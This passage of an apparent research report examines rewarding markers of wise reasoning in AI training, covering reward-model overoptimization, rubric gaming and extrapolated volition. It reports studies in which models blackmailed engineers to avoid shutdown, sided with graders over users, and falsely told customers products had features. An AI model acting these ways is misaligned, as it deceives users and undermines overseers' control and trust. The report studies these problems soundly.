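This second problem is probably the more serious one for scores of wise reasoning. Coders' scales stop at 3 and rubrics stop at 100%, so neither can produce a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. Reward models have no such limit, but the two they tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think independence usually fails in practice, and limiting the score doesn't prevent that.

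### What reward models prefer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized GPT-3 series language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

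One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality from this method followed a simple curve:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit, and $\beta$ reflects the damage from selecting too strongly. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues derived the curve from selections among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

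The regressional form can't explain a fall in quality, since in the normal case more selection always helps at least a little. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal form. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. They had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Kwa and colleagues, whose reward models looked light-tailed, suggest that the errors weren't independent of quality. Answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may tend to be bad in other ways.

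Those language models are very old now, and the "true" quality was itself a model's score. If style also misleads real raters, training could go wrong in a way this experiment could not detect.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later examined which features fool reward models. It compared four reward models' preferences with those of human majorities, using pairs of answers written to differ mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. In one pair about exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one claims only that it "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

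The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on both vagueness and jargon. Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature in an answer correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' (+0.36). Some of this gap may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, and a reward model can turn a small lead like this into a strong preference.

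The vague answer about exercise mentions many considerations but makes no claim that a reader could easily check. Advice to Willa could do the same by mentioning fairness, family history and everyone's feelings. A reward model that scores such answers highly would encourage a model to mention more considerations and say less about each. The vagueness questions were mostly about language technology, though, so the size of the effect in personal advice is unknown.

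### Writing a bad answer to a good rubric

A rubric seems harder to game because each criterion is specific. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Voices, One Reward*. They had a model write rubrics for 400 prompts, then told GPT-4o to write answers that would satisfy every criterion but be poor in any respect the rubric didn't cover. GPT-4o also rated their quality from 0 to 10.

This is the right kind of test, but it doesn't establish how often poor answers pass. The procedure has no step that scores the answers against the rubric before their quality is rated. A low rating could therefore mean either that the rubric had a gap or that GPT-4o wrote a bad answer that would have failed.

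One of the paper's examples has the same difficulty. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The first rubric gives the most weight to listing all the companies, while a better one gives credit for saying that this is impractical. The paper prints an answer that supposedly passes the first rubric, but it describes Apple and Amazon, so only a very lenient judge would pass it. The example still illustrates well how a rubric can penalize honesty about limits, since an answer explaining why the task was impossible would fail the main criteria.

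To address this, Fu and colleagues have a model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. The combined rubrics contain more criteria about ambiguity and suitable confidence, which are close to the markers of wise reasoning. For the question "What is huli?", a careful answer and one padded with doubtful claims scored the same under the original rubric. The combined rubric favored the careful answer, which gave the word's main meanings and asked for more context.

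They also used both kinds of rubric to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and tested it on difficult health questions:

| Score on health questions | Before training | One-role rubrics | Five-role rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.5 | 25.8 | 24.3 |
| Completeness | 14.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Context awareness | 16.9 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Instruction following | 34.0 | 35.5 | 42.0 |
| Communication quality | 40.6 | 43.0 | 55.1 |
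| Average | 25.6 | 28.7 | 32.1 |

Both kinds of rubric made the answers better, so rewarding written criteria doesn't have to backfire. The broader, five-role rubrics had an overall advantage over the narrower ones, but nearly all of it came from noticeably better communication and instruction following. They did slightly worse on accuracy and completeness.

### When raters dislike hedges

Much of the evidence suggests that training discourages models from using phrases like "perhaps" and "I may be wrong". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined human preference data of the kind developers use to train models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) found a similar bias in models used as judges, including GPT-4o. Rather than judging only whether the content was right,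 they marked answers down for phrases about confidence, and more heavily when the phrases expressed doubt.

Hedging doesn't always put people off. In the *MetaFaith* study, raters usually preferred answers that the study's prompts had made more candid about uncertainty. People's reactions may depend a good deal on how a hedge is worded and whether it seems useful.

This evidence is compatible with reward models' tendency to favor vague answers, because vague answers don't need hedges. "Exercise supports health" sounds confident without one. "I don't know whether this product has that feature" is specific about what the speaker doesn't know, but it disappoints the person who asked. Training could therefore remove honest admissions of uncertainty and leave empty generalities.

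Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, observed the first half of this in a simulated shop. An assistant helped customers find products, and the researchers controlled what it knew about the feature each customer wanted. They compared Llama 3 8B, a small model, before and after training that rewarded it for immediate user satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew | What it told the customer | Before (%) | After (%) |
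|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | It doesn't know | 62.3 | 9.7 |
| Nothing about the feature | The product has it | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | The product lacks it | 61.9 | 25.8 |
| The product lacks the feature | The product has it | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting what it believed; it didn't seem to have become confused about the products. They call this indifference to truth "bullshit", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Their index of it is 1 minus the absolute correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims, so a model whose claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs scores 1.

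The timing of the reward probably matters. A customer who is wrongly told that a cheap phone supports 5G is satisfied at once and discovers the mistake later. Similarly, Willa may be pleased with confident-sounding advice months before she finds out how her children get on. A developer who waited until then to collect ratings would be rewarding something closer to good advice.

Liang and colleagues also count "weasel words", vague qualifiers that let a speaker avoid a firm statement, as a form of bullshit. Their example is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." Someone counting markers might take two of its phrases for humility, but the speaker doesn't say what is uncertain or why. In their tests on political topics, weasel words were the most common form of bullshit.

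If this pattern is general, training on preferences alone would produce models that hedge to avoid controversy and sound sure when a user wants reassurance. Adding a reward for markers would restore hedges, but not necessarily in the answers that need them.

### Training on reasons

Some training on displayed reasoning does change how a model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) followed up research in which AI models sometimes acted very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. They tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

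Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas generalized further. It cut the model's misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the test had the model make its own choices instead of giving advice. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

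Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary, reports a comparison that bears directly on the markers. Training on answers that showed only the right behavior reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same answers also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of material modeled on the test.

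These results favor the optimists. If deliberation were only a matter of style, adding it to the training answers shouldn't have made the model behave so much better. But those answers paired deliberation with good decisions, and the researchers judged the model by its actions. Rewarding a model for sounding deliberative, whatever it decides, might have a different result. Blackmail is also plainly wrong, so a model can learn to avoid it without getting better at close cases such as Willa's.

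Separate audits are a better check than the training test, but they are also proxies. Anthropic makes this point about Petri, its automated auditing tool, in a report on having AI agents develop alignment training. The company also says it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a grader rewards the results, can also teach the model to act on what it believes the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another,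 and found that later versions sided more with the grader.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The o3 experiment suggests that this reason won't hold for much longer. It shows a preference that grew with training, in the direction that would cause trouble. However, the researchers had planted the beliefs that put the grader in conflict with the users, and the experiment doesn't show that the model was scheming against anyone.

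Rewarding the markers of wise reasoning would cause trouble when graders prefer an answer that doesn't serve the user. Suppose a model has learned that graders like balance. A user, Willa, mentions that her son is exploiting his sister, so the right answer is now one-sided. A model aimed at helping her would give that answer, while a model aimed at high grades might keep finding merit on both sides. In most other cases, the two models' answers would look the same.

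### Which remedies might work

Hiding the scoring criteria from a model gives little protection during training, because the model can gradually learn what the grader rewards from thousands of scores. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment had no written criteria, and the language models still learned to exploit them. Hidden criteria are more useful if developers keep them for a separate check and never train on them. Even then, some information about the criteria leaks into training each time developers choose a training method because it did well on the hidden test.

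Changing the criteria can help more. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of periodically collecting new ratings and training a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a training run into $k$ such rounds raises the final quality by:

$$\beta d \log k$$

Here $\beta$ and $d$ again stand for the damage from over-optimization and the distance moved, this time in reinforcement learning. Going from one round to two adds about $0.69\,\beta d$, and each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of rounds, to four and then eight. New rounds don't reduce regressional Goodhart, and they can't correct a preference that the raters share. If raters dislike honest doubt, they will keep penalizing it in each new round.

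Developers can also correct a bias in the reward model once they have noticed it. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer was vaguer, longer or more jargon-filled. This reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. But disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favored flattery less than people did and the retraining widened that gap.

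Another option is to optimize less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early. Stopping near the peak would avoid most of the damage, but a developer can't find the peak without a measure of quality that the training hasn't already exploited.

Rewarding accuracy is the best remedy where answers can be checked, because the reward then depends on what the developer wants. A small model penalized for misstated confidence learned to give informative confidence ratings with almost no loss of accuracy, and forecasters scored on accuracy did better than those scored on their reasoning. In the simulated shop, a reward for true claims would have made "I don't know" the best answer about an unlisted feature. The same approach could cover the factual parts of Willa's problem, but a developer who rewards only those parts may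 get a model that neglects the rest.

For problems without an answer key, Johnson and colleagues propose rewarding a model only when its stated strategy and its output are both right. Alternatively, they suggest developers could first train the model to recognize when a strategy such as humility is appropriate, and then train it to carry the strategy out.

The advantage over rewarding markers is clear in 100 invented cases for Daphne, the cardiologist. In 50 she should consult her colleague, and in the other 50 the patient needs treatment at once. A model that always recommends consulting would score 100 for humility if the scorer counted only the marker, but just 50 under the joint reward. To score 100 under the joint reward, it would have to tell the two kinds of case apart, which is much of what makes humility useful to a doctor.

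Johnson and colleagues propose this but report no test of it. Someone would have to decide which strategy is right in each case, and wise people may disagree. The model could also choose its answer first and then name a strategy that fits, much as models have explained multiple-choice answers without mentioning the hint that led to them.

A developer could rely less on what the model says about its strategy by rewarding pairs of answers. The developer would reward the model only if its advice to Willa changed when her son was exploiting his sister and stayed the same when only an irrelevant detail differed. This would turn a test of judgment into a training target, so the developer would need new kinds of cases to find out whether the model had learned to notice exploitation or only how such pairs usually differ.

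## Using markers of wisdom to define idealized reflection

If a developer rewards the wrong markers, Willa gets a worse adviser, but she can still ignore its advice. An error would matter more if criteria of wisdom helped define extrapolated volition for a very capable AI, because the error would affect what the AI tries to achieve.

The best-known version of the idea is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

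In harder cases, giving Fred a missing fact isn't enough. Suppose he wants to kill Steve and says it's because Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred who had grown as he wished would be horrified by it. Extrapolating a volition therefore means predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky adds the condition that they had "grown up farther together", since people don't normally develop alone in a padded cell.

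An AI serving humanity would look for wishes on which these extrapolated people agree. It would consider how strong and clear their preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky also wants to measure a conclusion's distance, meaning how difficult it would be to explain to the people it came from. Fred would readily accept a short-distance conclusion if someone explained it, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

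### Who decides what better reflection is

Yudkowsky notes that nobody can read a person's volition directly, so programmers would have to define a procedure for working it out. He jokes that a procedure could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves, which wouldn't be an extrapolation of Fred's volition even if someone called it that.

A decent procedure, once running, can work out what procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that one, but the first version has to be good enough to answer that question. Different first versions may also lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky doesn't mind this as long as people end up somewhere nice to live, but people would need some further standard to judge whether they had.

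Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) considers the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. We can judge a clock by whether it shows the right time, but on this view we can't judge reflection by whether it finds the right values, because the reflection is what makes them right. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call the novel brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards, and it isn't clear which verdict should count.

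Criteria of wisdom might settle such cases. Under this proposal, an idealized person's conclusions would count only if the person reached them through perspectival metacognition, which includes humility and attention to other viewpoints.

Nobody seems to have published exactly this proposal, but Tiberius comes close in *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*. She holds that correct judgments about what we have reason to do, all things considered, are the results of a wise process. She acknowledges that a full defense would need a comprehensive account of wisdom, which isn't available. Johnson and colleagues want people and AIs to let their values evolve toward a shared reflective equilibrium, in which general principles and judgments about particular cases fit together after repeated adjustment. But they don't use their six strategies to define what people ought to value.

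The proposal appeals largely because it specifies a way of thinking and leaves the conclusions open. A review of Tiberius's book *The Reflective Life* describes a similar approach, a theory of how to choose the goods of life rather than which ones to choose. A thought experiment by Yudkowsky helps explain the appeal. He imagines al-Qaeda members who are programming a superintelligence and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. They would reject any list of correct values he gave them but might accept advice on how to correct deep mistakes they don't know they are making. He thinks he should follow the same advice himself.

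Defining idealized reflection by a way of thinking may leave too much open, though. Johnson and colleagues say that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most models of wisdom also include concern for others. The con man who deceives the widow could be excellent at perspectival metacognition, and his idealized self might only be more skilled at deception. Requiring concern for others would exclude him, but the definition would then no longer be neutral about what people should care about. Carlsmith raises this problem for idealization in general. We can't tell from the facts why an idealized self should have empathy, or should decide when calm instead of angry. Requiring concern for others is probably still the right choice, but its supporters would have to defend it as a moral judgment.

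### Four uses of the same markers

Perspectival metacognition is an ability, and a system would need some way to recognize it. If the system relied on markers in a text, it could use them as the definition of good reflection, as evidence of it, as a training signal, or as a rule for when to stop reflecting. The distinction between these four uses and the arguments about how Goodhart's law affects each one are original analysis that builds on published work on optimization.

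Suppose Willa asks an AI what she would think about her children's quarrel after a year of reflection. If we define a good reflection as one that scores high on markers of wisdom, the score can't diverge from the goal, because they are the same thing. The Goodhart problem then lies in the choice of definition. People valued the markers because they seemed to accompany good thinking, but an AI that maximized them could produce a reflection that met the definition perfectly and was useless to Willa. She would need some other standard to call it a failure.

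Markers are safer as evidence. Once Willa has finished a reflection, a reader could take its discussion of her daughter's side as a modest reason to trust it, and the forecasting studies support about that much. The evidence gets weaker if the reader compares thousands of reflections and keeps the one with the highest score, or if the writer knows what the reader is looking for.

If developers use the markers as a training signal, the AI could end up predicting the reflection of someone other than Willa. After a year of finding out how her son behaves, the real Willa might be blunt and angry. If developers reward predictions that sound wise, the AI will learn to predict a gentler woman with more doubts. This is probably the most dangerous of the four uses, because the training affects every prediction and nobody can check the predictions, since the year they describe never happened.

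The last use is to let Willa's reflection continue until it sounds wise enough. This carries the same risk as checking data repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result. If a poor reflection has a 5% chance of passing each check by luck, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing at least one of 20 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A rule that requires expressed doubt could also stop Willa while she is still undecided, or keep her reflecting after she has worked out the answer.

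How much these effects matter depends on how the AI produces the reflection. Suppose it could run an exact simulation of Willa with the family's bank records, a year to think and several honest critics. Her conclusion would depend on her and those conditions, and nothing would push her words toward a high score on the markers. A reader could then use the markers much as they would with any other person.

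Suppose the AI instead generates a million possible reflections and keeps the one that scores best on the markers. If the scores are normally distributed, the best one will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, while the highest score in a study of 500 people would be about 3 above. Nobody knows whether the markers indicate anything useful at that extreme. AI safety researchers have made a related argument that searching possible futures for the most attractive one can turn up futures that only look good.

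An exact simulation is less exposed to this problem, but it would reproduce Willa's prejudices along with her good sense. And if developers tried a thousand sets of conditions and kept whichever produced the wisest-sounding Willa, they would be searching for a high score again. A language model asked to write what Willa would think isn't an exact simulation, and its training has already favored some ways of sounding thoughtful over others.

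### Two reflections on one question

Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reveal practices that seem normal now but that people would later regard as crimes, and he suggests keeping chimpanzees in cages as one possibility. Suppose the director of a medical laboratory thinks the cages are acceptable and wants to know what she would think after reflecting well. An AI produces two candidates, both invented for this example. The first reads:

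> I may be wrong about this, and I'd defer to people who study chimpanzees on what they feel. I've considered the views of patients, scientists and animal advocates, and each has some merit. Attitudes may change, and other kinds of research might call for a different answer. On balance, I still think the cages are acceptable.

The second reads:

> I went through ten years of our records. None of the forty studies led to a treatment, and cell cultures could have answered most of the questions. Half the animals pull out their hair. The ones we moved into larger groups stopped. I used to say they got used to the cages, but they don't. Keeping them there is wrong, and we should end it.

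A filter might score each text for signs of the six strategies that Johnson and colleagues list, on the coders' scale from 1 to 3:

| Strategy | First reflection | Second reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 3 | 2 |
| Scenario flexibility | 2 | 1 |
| Context adaptability | 2 | 2 |
| Epistemic deference | 3 | 1 |
| Perspective seeking | 3 | 1 |
| Viewpoint balancing | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.50 | 1.33 |

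The filter selects the first reflection. Even if a generous coder gave the second one an extra point for every strategy, its score would rise only to 2.33.

But the second director did more of what the strategies are for. She looked for information she lacked, checked an old belief against it and gave the belief up. The first director says she would defer to people who study chimpanzees, but doesn't report anything they have found. If the records had shown a dozen new treatments and healthy animals, the first director could have said exactly the same thing, while the second would have had no argument.

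The example shows only that the markers can favor the reflection that is less informed by the facts. It doesn't prove that the cages are wrong, because the second director doesn't discuss patients whom future experiments might help, and ten years of records from one laboratory may be misleading. A filter that rewarded changes of mind would be no better, because it would favor converts of every kind.

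Across many questions, such a filter would probably produce an idealized director who mostly agrees with the present one but expresses her views more politely, which would defeat much of the purpose of extrapolating her values. In the 1850s, it might well have selected the moderates over the abolitionists, whose reasoning was less complex.

### Conditions, tests and approval

One alternative is to set conditions on what goes into a reflection and ignore how the result sounds. The director would get accurate records, plenty of time and critics who disagree with one another. Developers could choose these conditions before seeing any conclusion, and an AI couldn't satisfy them by adding wise-sounding phrases. But a person can read every record and still rationalize, and someone has to choose the critics.

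Carlsmith shows that even full information may not be enough. A person who reads the same books in a different order might end up with different values. A being that could take in all the facts, which he calls "galaxy Joe", might need a brain the size of a galaxy. In his example, galaxy Joe tells him it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead of something he can't understand. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen further than he has or gone badly wrong. More time doesn't settle the matter either. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for longer might be better, and he sees no natural place to stop.

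Developers could also test whether a reflection responds to reasons, as researchers have begun to do with models' moral verdicts. They would rerun the director's reflection with different records and check whether her conclusion changed. This would quickly show that the first reflection does not respond to reasons. But the testers must already know which facts ought to matter. If they think an animal's distress is morally irrelevant, they will count the second director's change of mind as a failure. The test therefore works best for considerations that nearly everyone accepts, and it is least useful when people want to learn something new from reflection.

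Another approach is to ask actual people for approval along the way. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has automatic authority over him, so he has to choose which ones to listen to. He would trust a "ghost" version of himself that could travel anywhere and see how other people live, but his confidence would fade as the ghost and its successors became harder to understand. One reply to his essay recommends small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next. The director, for example, might first agree to read the records, then to spend a month with the animals, and only later to any change in how she thinks.

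Small steps make it easier for people to notice when something has gone wrong, but errors can accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being sound, a sequence of 100 has only a 37% chance of containing no bad step. A bad early step might also corrupt the self that has to approve the later ones. Carlsmith observes that self-approval is easy to get in any case, since someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

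Approval by people as they are now has the opposite problem. Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. He worries that this would give people of the past a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He leaves open whether a Last Judge would be necessary.

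### Letting people judge which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask real people to compare values instead of simulating idealized people. They count one value as wiser than another in a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what really mattered about the other, or balance it against something else that matters.

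They tested the method with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what they would pay attention to in answering. If a participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made, until it could summarize a value that they recognized as their own.

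GPT-4 also wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from values that are highly ranked themselves.

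The participants' judgments differed from the results of a marker-based filter on one point: they thought it wiser for a chatbot to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a bulleted list of diverse viewpoints. A scorer who counts perspectives would probably prefer the list.

The graph is also easier to inspect than extrapolated volition, which Klingefjord and colleagues criticize for treating people as black boxes. Anyone can look up which values ranked highly and trace them back to what participants said. When the researchers showed people where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. A later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), treats the graph as a way to identify a group's wisest values.

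The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. They could check for this by also having GPT-4 write a story for the reverse of each change. If majorities approved both, they would be responding to GPT-4's storytelling. Without this check, a model that is good at making changes sound wise could reintroduce the markers through the stories.

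The graph is also sparse. Eighty-five values make 3,570 possible pairs, so 100 arrows connect at most about 3% of them directly. Many pairs don't need comparing because they concern different questions, but the ranking still depends heavily on chains of arrows. If people think B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, PageRank counts this as evidence that C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this assumption over a single step and say that longer chains need more research. They also accept that the method can find only wisdom that some participants already have.

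### The case for reasoning that people can check

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a winning entry in a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, argues that developers should not aim for wise AI yet. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively. It compares wisdom to one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network suggests strong moves almost at once but can't explain them. The essay compares careful reasoning to AlphaGo's separate search through possible continuations.

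People can easily report an intuition but often can't justify it, and they may invent their reasons afterwards. An AI with better intuitions than ours might therefore give good advice that we couldn't check, while we were still unsure of its goals. The essay recommends building a "Peter Singer AI" before a "Dalai Lama AI". The first, named after the philosopher, would start from widely shared moral intuitions and work out their implications in steps that people can follow. The second would be full of insights that nobody can verify. The essay allows that people might hand important decisions to a wise AI once they had good reason to trust it.

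The published replies are brief. One reader agrees and would improve the reasoning that models write out rather than the computation behind each word. Another holds the opposite view but leaves the argument for later.

The objections that follow are this report's own analysis. The essay defines wisdom as intuitive, whereas Johnson and colleagues define it largely by strategies for managing intuitions and other rules of thumb. A system that used those strategies openly would be closer to the Singer AI. But a model's written steps may not be what produced its answer, so the Singer AI needs a faithful account of its reasoning as much as the other kind does. The essay includes this requirement, but researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that a model meets it.

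Checkable reasoning also needs starting assumptions. If the laboratory director shares a widespread intuition that animals don't matter much, a Singer AI could correctly derive the implications of that intuition and still approve the cages. People would have to judge which intuitions to give up, which extrapolated volition was supposed to help them do.

The essay's advice is still sound for a first attempt at predicting what people would want. An AI could show the director the records, explain how each one bears on the cages and let her dispute any step. This would limit the AI to conclusions she could come to understand, so it might miss others. Yudkowsky can imagine handing the world to a volition that nobody now understands, but even he would want a comprehensible reason to do it.
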